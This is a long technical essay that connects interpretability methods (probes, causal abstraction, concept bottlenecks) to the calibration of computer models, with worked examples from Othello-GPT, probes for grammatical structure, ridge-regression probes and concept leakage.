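A probe maps the system's activations to the theory's variable, the opposite direction to a simulator, but its misfit can be divided in the same way. The bottleneck fits this comparison least well, because engineers build the theory's concepts into the network, so theory and system are no longer separate. Here, the answers that the bottleneck must reproduce serve as the system, and they come from the training data or from an unrestricted network that the bottleneck replaces.

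The size of the discrepancy depends on which maps are permitted. In calibration, the simulator is fairly rigid and δ is the flexible term, but in interpretability the flexible term can be θ itself, and a map with enough freedom can absorb the misfit entirely. This is another reason to require simple maps, as Li and colleagues did. A small discrepancy is therefore evidence for the theory only if the map was too simple to produce it alone.

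The definition of δ also has to change slightly. For a physical parameter, δ was the misfit at the true value of θ. A probe's weights have no true value, so δ has to be the misfit at the best fit instead. The calibration literature sometimes uses this wording. Kennedy and O'Hagan wrote of the inadequacy that shows "from even the best-fitting parameter values", and *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes the discrepancy in much the same way. The two definitions gave different answers for the simple machine because the best line was not the true one. That problem does not arise for a probe, so L₂ calibration, whose best fit is a doubtful substitute for the true value of a physical parameter, is the natural choice here, though the best fit still depends on which inputs the researcher includes.

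### Who has made this connection before?

The translation is an inference from two literatures, and nobody appears to have published it in full. The closest precedent is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It treats an explanation as a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network. The researcher specifies the questions and how often each one counts, the set of permitted explanations, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation *e* is its average error,

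*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*).

The lowest risk that any permitted explanation achieves is the *residual risk*, which plays the same role as the average size of δ. The paper distinguishes this misspecification from estimation error, which comes from limited data and arbitrary choices in the analysis. It also distinguishes misspecification from non-identifiability and from cases where the researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as treating a concept's readability as evidence that the network computes it.

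Probes, concept bottlenecks and causal abstraction all fit this framework. For example, *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is how often a network's output matches the theory's prediction after the researcher swaps in an internal value from another input. It equals 1 − *L* if every swap counts equally and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. So the statistical half of the translation already exists, although the paper reaches it without citing the calibration literature.

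*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends an exact theory of abstraction to cases where a simple causal model only approximates a detailed one, and calls the gap between the two models a discrepancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) cites two papers on modelling physical and biological systems for the point that non-identifiability shows up as high variance. One of those two papers, *Think before you fit* (2025), cites Kennedy and O'Hagan.

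### Adding the world

Calibration involves a model and a system. Most networks are models of something else, so interpretability usually involves an explanation, a network and the phenomenon the network models. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain in which the network approximates the phenomenon and the explanation approximates the network. Either approximation can fail without the other. A network is *reliable* if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is *faithful* if it matches the network.

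Suppose a network predicts how far the robot vacuum cleaner rolls after its motor cuts out. The reference theory says that the distance is proportional to the robot's speed, and it has no variable for the floor covering. On one input the robot is on smooth tiles and rolls 10 centimetres. The network predicts 9.6. With the constant that best matches the network over all inputs, the theory predicts 8, because that constant is a compromise between tiles and carpet. But the researcher fitted the constant to only a few examples, and the theory as fitted predicts 7.5. The gap between the world and the fitted theory is

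10 − 7.5 = (10 − 9.6) + (9.6 − 8) + (8 − 7.5) = 0.4 + 1.6 + 0.5.

The 0.4 is *network error*, the network's error about the world. The 1.6 is *theory-network mismatch*, the difference that remains between theory and network after the best permitted fit. The 0.5 is *fitting error*, which a better fit of the same theory would remove. More examples would reduce only the fitting error. To reduce the mismatch without changing the network, the researcher would have to change the theory, perhaps by adding a variable for the floor.

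A fourth quantity, *theory-world error*, is the theory's own error about the world, whatever the network does, and isn't a term in the sum. To measure it, the researcher would fit the constant to real rolling distances instead of the network's predictions. If the theory then predicted 8.3, its error on this input would be 1.7, rather than the 2.0 between 10 and 8. MOGP Emulator's *The Best Input Approach* similarly warns that the best value of a parameter will differ between a simulator and a more advanced version of it. Likewise, the constant that best connects the theory to the network may differ from the one that best connects it to the world.

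A theory can have either theory-world error or theory-network mismatch without the other. If the network had also learned to ignore the floor covering, the theory could match it perfectly and still be wrong about tiles. The mismatch would be large if the theory correctly included the floor covering but the network ignored it, even though the theory would have no error about the world. A bad fit to the network is therefore not by itself evidence against the theory as an account of the world.

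### Why the errors need not add up as averages

On a single input the three differences always add up, because each number in the middle is subtracted once and added once. The differences are signed, so they can cancel. On another input the robot might roll 10 centimetres while the network predicts 11.6 and the best-fitting theory predicts 10. The network error is −1.6 and the mismatch is +1.6, so the theory gets the right answer even though it fits the network badly.

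Researchers usually report averages of squared errors, which have no signs. In the first example the square of the whole gap is 6.25, but the squares of its parts are 0.16, 2.56 and 0.25, which make only 2.97. The missing 3.28 is twice the sum of the products of each pair of errors:

2 × (0.4 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.5) = 3.28.

Over many inputs, the average squares add up only if these products average to zero. The product of mismatch and fitting error does so if the theory's prediction is linear in θ and "best" means least squares over the same inputs, because the orthogonality condition that Plumlee imposed on δ then holds by construction. No similar condition guarantees this for network error, which may well be largest on the inputs where the theory fits worst.

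*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a researcher predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades. A straight line based on their grades in Portuguese has an average squared error of 16.0, and a neural network that uses all the available information has one of 8.9. The square roots of these errors are 4.0 and 2.98, and the typical distance between the two sets of predictions could be anything from the difference of these roots to their sum. The average squared difference between the line and the network could therefore be anywhere between about 1 and 49, so the researcher can't find it by subtracting one error from the other, which gives 7.1. Finding it requires comparing the line's predictions with the network's directly, which takes very little computation.

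The split also applies only to the quantity that the researcher compares. Oh and Jin argue that a perfectly reliable network with a perfectly faithful explanation could still work differently from the phenomenon, since reliability concerns only outcomes and faithfulness concerns only the network. They allow that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon if outside theory or experiments support it. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, make a similar point with networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing indicated that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Such a network agrees closely with Newton's theory on a planet's position, and the mismatch appears only when the researcher compares something else, such as the forces.

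### What full access to the network changes

An engineer may only be able to afford a few dozen test welds, but a researcher can run a network on as many inputs as the computing budget allows, and can read or overwrite its activations. Once θ is fixed, the researcher can find the discrepancy on any input by running both the network and the theory and subtracting, without needing a Gaussian process to estimate it between observations. The researcher can also test whether the method still "finds" the theory in a copy of the network with random weights, a control that an engineer can't run on a weld.

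Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, divide a simulator's discrepancy into two parts. A modeller can assess *internal* discrepancy by experimenting on the simulator, for instance by replacing broad age groups with finer ones and seeing how much the output changes. *External* discrepancy, which includes processes that nobody thought to model, can't be assessed this way and requires judgement. With full access to a network, we can measure its mismatch with a theory even when nobody knows which variable is missing. Measuring network error or theory-world error still requires observations of the world, which are usually noisy and expensive.

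Even without measurement noise, results can vary with the choice of inputs. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in a small language model, gpt2-small, on the task of working out who receives something in a story. The effects differed widely between inputs of the same kind. Across a broader set of tests, modest changes to the data or the analysis settings often produced very different *circuits*, the parts of a network that a researcher holds responsible for a behaviour. A researcher who averages over a sample of inputs therefore still faces fitting error.

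Unlimited data doesn't remove non-identifiability either, as the simple machine showed, but interventions sometimes can. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. Two internal units each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation uses only the first unit, another uses only the second, and a third uses both. All three reproduce every output, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them. A preference for simplicity doesn't help, because the two one-unit explanations are equally simple. If the first unit is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that leaves out that unit predicts 0. Forcing the second unit instead rules out the other one-unit explanation, which leaves the correct explanation, the one that uses both units.

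This worked because someone knew which units to force. Finding interventions that separate the candidates in a large network is an open problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm could be aligned with different parts of it.

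Researchers who intervene on a network must also decide which change to the activations counts as setting the theory's variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the danger with an imagined conversation. Sofia believes that *A* causes *B*, and predicts that setting *B* to 5 will leave *A* unchanged. Omar sets *B* to 5, but *A* changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on *A* as well, and accepts only a later attempt that gives the result she predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule like hers, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the ordinary observations. A researcher who searches for whichever alignment map makes the theory succeed runs a similar risk. The theory can fail the test again if the researcher restricts the map in advance and tests it on swaps not used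 to choose it.

### Does the fitted map have a true value?

A probe's weights resemble O'Hagan's tuning parameters, because the probe is the researcher's tool. This removes much of the difficulty that calibration has with physical parameters. Several probes may fit equally well, but the lowest error that any permitted probe can reach is a single number, so a researcher can learn how badly a theory fits a network without learning where in the network the theory's variables are.

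The difficulty returns when the researcher wants to know what the network's parts do. On a realist view, a network implements one particular algorithm, and an alignment map is right or wrong about where each step takes place. The map is then more like a physical parameter, and *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) notes that a discrepancy term corrects estimates of physical parameters much less than it corrects predictions. By analogy, a researcher who adds a flexible correction to a mistaken theory might predict the network's behavior very well and still be wrong about what its parts do.

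Calibration also offers a way to report results when a parameter has no unique true value. Goldstein and colleagues recommend history matching in that case, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* independently recommends much the same for networks. If several explanations fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them, not just the one the method returned.

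## What does a probe show when its labels come from the wrong theory?

The lowest error that any permitted probe can reach measures how badly a theory fits a network, but it depends on both the theory's labels and how complicated a probe the researcher permits. Experiments with the board game Othello show how easily a researcher can mistake one cause of a high error for the other. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs.

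Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict possible next moves. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board, yet on new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02 percent. Li and colleagues therefore used probes to test whether the activations recorded the state of the board.

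### Training and scoring a probe

Li and colleagues labelled Othello-GPT's activations with the true state of the board and trained separate probes on each of its eight layers. Each layer produces 512 numbers after every move. For a single square, a linear probe computes three weighted sums of these numbers, one each for black, white and empty, and its answer is the label with the largest sum. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that the right label gets the largest sum, while the network's weights stay fixed. They scored the probe on a fifth of the examples, held back from training, so that it could not do well by memorising.

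A probe's score means little without a baseline. An Othello game starts with four discs and every move adds one, so an average of about 47 percent of the squares are empty over a sixty-move game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73 percent of the time. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and these were right 71 to 73 percent of the time. Linear probes on the trained network were right 77 to 80 percent of the time, which is a small gain given that the network almost never predicts an illegal move.

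Li and colleagues then tried a *non-linear* probe, which computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and combines the results in a second set of weighted sums. It was right up to 98.3 percent of the time on the trained network, but only about 74 percent of the time on the random copy. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

Chen and Chin (2026) point out in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* that an expressive probe can score well by learning to compute the labels instead of reading them off the network. A more flexible probe is therefore not always the better choice. In Othello, for example, a short program can turn a list of moves into a board. A probe flexible enough to imitate that program would score perfectly on any network whose activations preserve the moves, including one with random weights.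 Li and colleagues' probe scored low on the random copy, so it was not doing the whole calculation, but it could still have been doing the last step.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels and kept the probe linear. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so a black disc's label depended on whose turn it was. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes reached 99.6 percent.

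In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and scored linear probes with both sets of labels. The first two columns of scores show their results, in percent correct. The last column shows the scores for Li and colleagues' non-linear probes on the original network, which has the same design.

| Layer | Linear probe, black or white | Linear probe, mine or yours | Non-linear probe, black or white |
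|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 95.4 |

At every layer, the simple probe with the new labels did better than the complicated probe with the old ones.

The reason is a piece of arithmetic. For a disc on some square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let *c* be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Then

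*c* = *m* × *t*.

For example, if white is about to move (*t* = −1) and the disc is "yours" (*m* = −1), the disc is black (*c* = +1). Suppose that the activations contain *m* and *t* but not their product. A linear probe can then compute only something of the form *a* + *bm* + *dt*, and answer "black" when this is positive. To be right in all four cases, it needs

*a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and *a* − *b* − *d* > 0 for the two black cases,

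*a* + *b* − *d* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 for the two white cases.

Adding the first pair gives 2*a* > 0, and adding the second pair gives 2*a* < 0, so no choice of weights works. If the four cases are equally common, *c* is uncorrelated with *m* and with *t*, so the best-fitting *b* and *d* are both zero. The probe can still identify empty squares but does no better than chance on the colour of the discs, which is why the linear scores for black or white are so close to 73 percent.

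A non-linear probe avoids the problem because it can multiply. If *R*(*u*) stands for *u* when *u* is positive and zero otherwise, then

*c* = *R*(*m* + *t*) + *R*(−*m* − *t*) − 1,

which needs only two sums in the probe's first set. The non-linear probe could therefore supply a multiplication that the network had never done. This is a case of the flexible map absorbing a mismatch that belongs to the vocabulary. With enough flexibility, the two vocabularies would fit equally well, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. Only a restriction on the probe lets the scores differ.

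"Black" and "white" describe the board correctly, but the network groups the discs differently, by whether they belong to the player about to move. Hazineh and colleagues argue that "mine" and "yours" are the more natural labels, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's own. A human onlooker sees two fixed colours, but the network has to predict the moves of both sides, as Nanda notes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The probe's success also depends on which positions are used. If Li and colleagues had used only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and their linear probe would have succeeded.

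### Does the network use the new labels?

Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing one square of the board represented in the network. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had already run a similar test with their black-and-white probe, adjusting the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the altered board. That method left an average of 0.12 errors, so intervening through the less suitable vocabulary worked almost as well. It worked because each test altered a single position without changing whose turn it was, so turning a black disc white was the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or "yours" into "mine", depending on who was to move.

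The network might also have kept a second record of the board elsewhere in its activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for one at the end of the sixth layer. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.4 percent of the time. For each square, they set the activations to zero along the two directions that distinguish the three labels, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was right 33 percent of the time, which they treat as chance for three labels. They conclude that the representation is unique, but the test only shows that no second linear copy exists at that layer, because a linear probe would miss a copy stored in a more complicated form.

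The board explains only part of the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often identifies the legal moves correctly in a layer before the full board becomes readable. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are left. Changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions, so it may be using both the board and simpler rules.

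Another description fits about as well as the improved vocabulary. The linear probes treat the board as 192 separate facts, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, confirmed the 99 percent score and then built a probe with one set of numbers for the squares, another for the labels, and a rule for combining them. It also reached 99 percent, with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304, and using it to change the network's representation of the board worked about as well. A standard mathematical compression of the linear probes to the same size scored only 85 percent, so the directions for different squares share some structure. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network stores squares and labels separately, and equal scores could not show that it does.

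If nobody had thought of "mine" and "yours", the linear probes' 75 percent score would have looked like evidence that the network had no simple record of the board. A low score may mean that the information is missing, but it may also mean that the network holds it under another description, at another layer, or in a form too complicated for the kind of probe used, or that the researcher trained the probe on too few examples. More data would fix only the last problem, and no amount would have helped a linear probe for black and white. Comparing the first vocabulary with a second one did help, and the same comparison can serve as a more general test.

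### Labelling the same sentences with different grammars

We can use the rules of Othello to work out what is on the board and to make a reasonable guess at what a player needs to know, but linguists have no comparable rules that settle the structure of a sentence. In a *dependency grammar*, each word attaches to another word, its head, so that a sentence forms a tree. Universal Dependencies (UD), the most common scheme, connects content words, such as nouns and verbs, directly to each other. A newer scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes some function words heads, including auxiliary verbs and prepositions. In "has chased the cat from the room", UD puts "chased" at the top of the tree and connects it to "room". SUD puts "has" at the top, and connects "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

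In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues fitted Hewitt and Manning's (2019) *structural probe* to BERT and ELMo in 13 languages, using both kinds of label. The probe applies a linear transformation to each word's activations, chosen so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree. A second probe estimates how far each word lies below the top of the tree. The score is the share of words that the two probes together attach to the right head.

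UD fitted better than SUD on average, by three percentage points at BERT's seventh layer and by four when the probe could combine all the layers. The gap was more than ten points in Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted better in Basque, and there was no clear difference in Finnish, Korean and Turkish. The gap hardly changed when the researchers cut every language's training data to the size of the smallest set, so a shortage of examples does not explain it.

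The structural probe may recover UD trees better than SUD trees simply because SUD trees are taller. Their average height is 5.9 links, compared with 4.2 for UD, and the extra height in each language was strongly correlated with UD's advantage there (0.82). To check whether SUD is harder to learn in general, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full-scale parsers on both schemes and found almost no difference (89.6 percent for SUD and 89.9 for UD). But a full-scale parser is much more flexible than the probe, so this check can't show whether the gap arises because the models organise sentences more in the manner of UD or because of the kind of map that the probe permits. Simple arithmetic resolved the same ambiguity in Othello, but nobody has a comparable derivation for grammar.

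Labels can also change what a probe shows when the scores barely differ. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) probed a multilingual version of BERT for semantic roles (who did what to whom), using three labeling schemes on the same English sentences. PropBank had 5 role labels in the data, VerbNet had 23 and FrameNet had 189. The probe was small and learned how much weight to give each layer. It was right 96 percent of the time with PropBank, 94 percent with VerbNet and 92 percent with FrameNet, so all three schemes could be considered successful.

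The probes relied on different layers, though. To represent the verb, the PropBank probe drew on the layers that were also most useful for syntax, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes drew on lower layers that encode the identity of the word. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet, unlike English PropBank, assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings. In German, PropBank behaved like the other two, apparently because its labels came from a corpus that annotators had first marked up with FrameNet. The depth at which BERT appears to handle semantic roles therefore depends partly on the labels.

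### Looking for what a grammar leaves out

Chen and Chin took another approach. They trained structural probes on UD, then looked for variation that UD has no way to describe. Their sentences came in sets of three, such as:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three, UD puts one link between the second subject ("him" or "he") and its verb ("eat" or "ate"). If the activations reflected only UD's distances, the probe should find the same distance each time. Instead, compared with the "see" sentences, the subject and verb were closer together in the "think" sentences and further apart in the "expect" sentences. The pattern appeared at most layers in all 13 language models tested, which came from four families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The shifts were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a distance of 2 to 3.

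The extra word "to" could explain why the distance grew in the "expect" sentences, but not why it shrank in the "think" sentences, where the subject and verb are still next to each other. To rule out the main verb's meaning as the cause, Chen and Chin also compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The distance was again larger for the second sentence in every model.

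Chen and Chin's own explanation comes from minimalist syntax, a theory associated with Noam Chomsky. In this theory, a sentence forms in stages called *phases*, and later steps can't reach most of the interior of a completed phase. Chen and Chin add the assumption that a network represents words in the same completed phase as closer together. In both the "expect" and the "think" sentences, a phase boundary separates the subject and verb, which should push them apart. But only the "think" sentences have a further phase that contains both words, which should bring them closer together.

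This correctly predicts a smaller distance with "think" than with "expect", but it doesn't predict a smaller distance with "think" than with "see", because nothing in the theory determines whether the push or the pull should be stronger. Chen and Chin call their explanation one possible account and treat the pattern itself as the firmer result. That seems right, because a pattern that remains while the theory's variable stays constant is good evidence that the theory lacks something, but weaker evidence about what it lacks. The same is true of the residuals from a straight line fitted to a machine with friction.

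An intervention gives Chen and Chin's account some support. They replaced the activations at the main verb with those from a sentence of the other type, leaving the words unchanged. They predicted that this would move the subject and verb closer together and "what" and the subject further apart, or the reverse, depending on the direction of the swap. Both distances changed as predicted, for swaps in both directions, in 8 of the 13 models. The test shows that one part of the activations affects another, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the model's choice of words depends on phases.

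Most research on grammar in language models has not tested its labels in this way. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what these models know about syntax. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering the grammatical information they were looking for, and the success rate was much the same for every kind of grammar. The models' behaviour varies far more. On a standard test in which a model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, median accuracy was above 85 percent for every type of agreement (as between a subject and its verb) but below 75 percent for binding (what a word such as "herself" can refer to).

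Some of the 85 percent may reflect a reluctance to publish failures. Even so, a method that succeeds this often, and equally often whether the models handle the grammar well or badly, gives little help in choosing between theories of grammar. Graichen and colleagues also found that in 81 percent of the work, researchers only observed the models without intervening on them. They recommend, among other things, that researchers make their theoretical commitments more explicit.

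### When a probe reads directions that the network hardly uses

In the Othello experiments, too, a high score did not guarantee that the network used the information the probe decoded. Hazineh and colleagues' probes for "mine" and "yours" were most accurate in the last two layers, yet altering the board representation there had no effect on the network's next move. The intervention worked mainly in the middle layers. In a one-layer network, probes could decode the board, but interventions on it again had no effect.

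In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain one way this can happen even with the right labels. They studied probes that predict a number rather than a category, and fitted them both by ordinary least squares and by *ridge regression*, which discourages large weights by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see one direction at a time. Let *z* be the activation along a single direction and *f* the quantity to predict, both measured from their averages. If the directions are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on each one is the *w* that minimises Σ(*wz*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)² + λ*w*² over *n* examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives

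*w* = covariance of *z* and *f* / (variance of *z* + λ/*n*).

Suppose the network uses direction A, which has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. It does not use direction B, which has a variance of 0.0001 and happens to have a covariance of 0.001 with the target. Without a penalty, the weight on A is 1/4 = 0.25 and the weight on B is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, so the probe points almost entirely along B. If λ/*n* is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points almost entirely along A. Least squares includes B because it makes the predictions slightly better. But moving the activations along the unpenalised probe's direction mostly moves them along B, so the network's output hardly changes.

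The researchers tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor of such a sequence must track the probability of each hidden state, so the right variables are known exactly. The other was the language model Llama-2-7B, which they probed for the birth years of 8,000 people. For each probe, they changed the activations along its direction and measured how far the network's output was from what the new value should produce. They compared the probes with a direction fitted only to the results of such interventions.

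| How the direction was fitted | Small network: prediction error | Small network: intervention error | Llama: prediction error | Llama: intervention error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Fitted to interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.689 | 6.4 |

On both networks, the unpenalised probe gave the best predictions and the worst interventions. On Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the direction fitted to interventions (85 degrees on Llama and 90 on the small network), while the ridge probe's direction was within 30 degrees of the fitted one on both networks.

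Testing on new examples, the usual precaution against a misleading fit, caught the problem only on Llama. There the unpenalised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's barely changed. On the small network, the unpenalised probe still predicted new examples about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though interventions along its direction had no effect. Emneby and colleagues don't know why the directions the small network ignores are correlated with the target. Sampling noise can't explain the correlation in their main experiment, which covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

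Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work, as they did for the ridge probes in the table. The advice is sensible, but the evidence so far comes from one small network and one language model. The theory also covers only probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes, including those for Othello, predict categories. The interventions on Llama were only partly successful. The outputs are decades of birth, so an error of 7.1 means a typical miss of about 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention. They also chose the penalty and measured its success on the same data, but because they had only about a dozen penalties to choose from, this probably improved the ridge probe's results very little.

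Suppose a probe predicts the robot vacuum cleaner's position perfectly on new pictures. The activations must then contain enough information to compute the position with the kind of function the probe is allowed to use. But the controller might steer by the brightness of the window, which happens to depend on position in the room where the pictures were taken. Or it might record the position and never use it, or use it through directions other than the probe's. A score on pictures from the same room can't distinguish these cases. Moving a lamp might distinguish them, as might overwriting the activations and watching where the robot goes.

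## What happens in a concept bottleneck when the concepts are incomplete or wrong?

A probe can decode a variable that the network never uses. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem because the network can reach its answer only through the theory's variables. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks and tried it on two tasks. One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other sorted bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

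### Three ways to train a bottleneck

The network has two parts. A concept predictor *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores, ĉ = *g*(*x*), and a final layer *f* turns the scores into an answer, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). Each training example has an input, human labels *c* for the concepts and the correct answer *y*. *L*_C is the error in the concept scores, and *L*_Y is the error in the answer.

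In *independent* training, *g* learns to minimise *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*), and *f* learns separately to minimise *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*). The final layer sees only true concepts until the network goes into use. In *sequential* training, *g* learns in the same way, but *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions instead of the true concepts. In *joint* training, both parts learn at once to minimise

*L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*).

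λ sets how heavily training penalizes errors in predicting the concepts. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. When λ is very large, training approaches sequential training.

| Training | Knee grade, typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds, percent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
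| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck cost no accuracy on knees and a few percentage points on birds, where joint training closed most of the gap.

A user can also *intervene* by correcting a concept score and letting the final layer recompute the answer. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But a joint network trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1 did slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its final layer relied on scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

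### Where the missing information goes

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested bottlenecks on pictures of ten equally common types of clothing and accessories, using a deliberately incomplete set of eight concepts. These concepts distinguish only six categories. "Tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, "shoes" covers sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, and the other four types each have their own category. Someone who knew only the true concepts would have to pick one type for each category, and so would be right at most 60 percent of the time.

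Two bottlenecks that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the final layer were right 52 and 58 percent of the time. A standard bottleneck, which passes on scores between 0 and 1, was right 91 percent of the time. It was trained on the same concept labels, so its scores must have carried the extra information, an effect researchers call *leakage*.

As an example of leakage, suppose the predictor gives "tops" a score of 0.99 for a T-shirt, 0.95 for a pullover and 0.90 for a shirt. All three scores are above 0.5, so the concept predictions look perfect, but the final layer can use the differences in score to tell the garments apart.

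Under joint training, hiding the garment in the score lowers the total error unless λ is above about 20. By the usual logarithmic measure, a score of *s* for a concept that is present has an error of −ln *s*. The three scores have errors of 0.010, 0.051 and 0.105, or 0.056 on average. A final layer that had to guess between three equally likely garments would have an error of ln 3, or 1.10. Even with a larger λ, the predictor could move the scores closer together, which reduces the concept error, and the final layer could magnify the differences with larger weights.

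Something similar happened to the simple machine, whose fitted rate absorbed some of the friction. In both cases the predictions are good, but a number with a familiar name no longer measures the quantity it is named after. Replacing that number with the true value can then make the predictions worse, as it did for the machine at high effort. When Kalampalikis and colleagues gave the standard bottleneck the true concepts, its accuracy fell back to about 60 percent.

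A concept score can compensate for much more than the machine's parameter could, because the predictor computes new scores for every picture, while the parameter had to be a single compromise across all efforts. But people have labelled the true concepts, so a researcher can compare the scores with them, whereas the machine's owner had no way to look up the true rate.

### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts:

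Λ = max(accuracy of the network − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

For the clothing network, Λ is 91.2 − 60.0 = 31.2 percentage points. A positive Λ is direct evidence that the vocabulary is incomplete, because the pictures must contain information about the answer that the concepts leave out. But Λ is zero whenever the true concepts determine the answer, whatever is wrong with the scores. So it can never be positive for Koh and colleagues' birds, because they gave every bird of a species the same attributes and those attributes identify the species.

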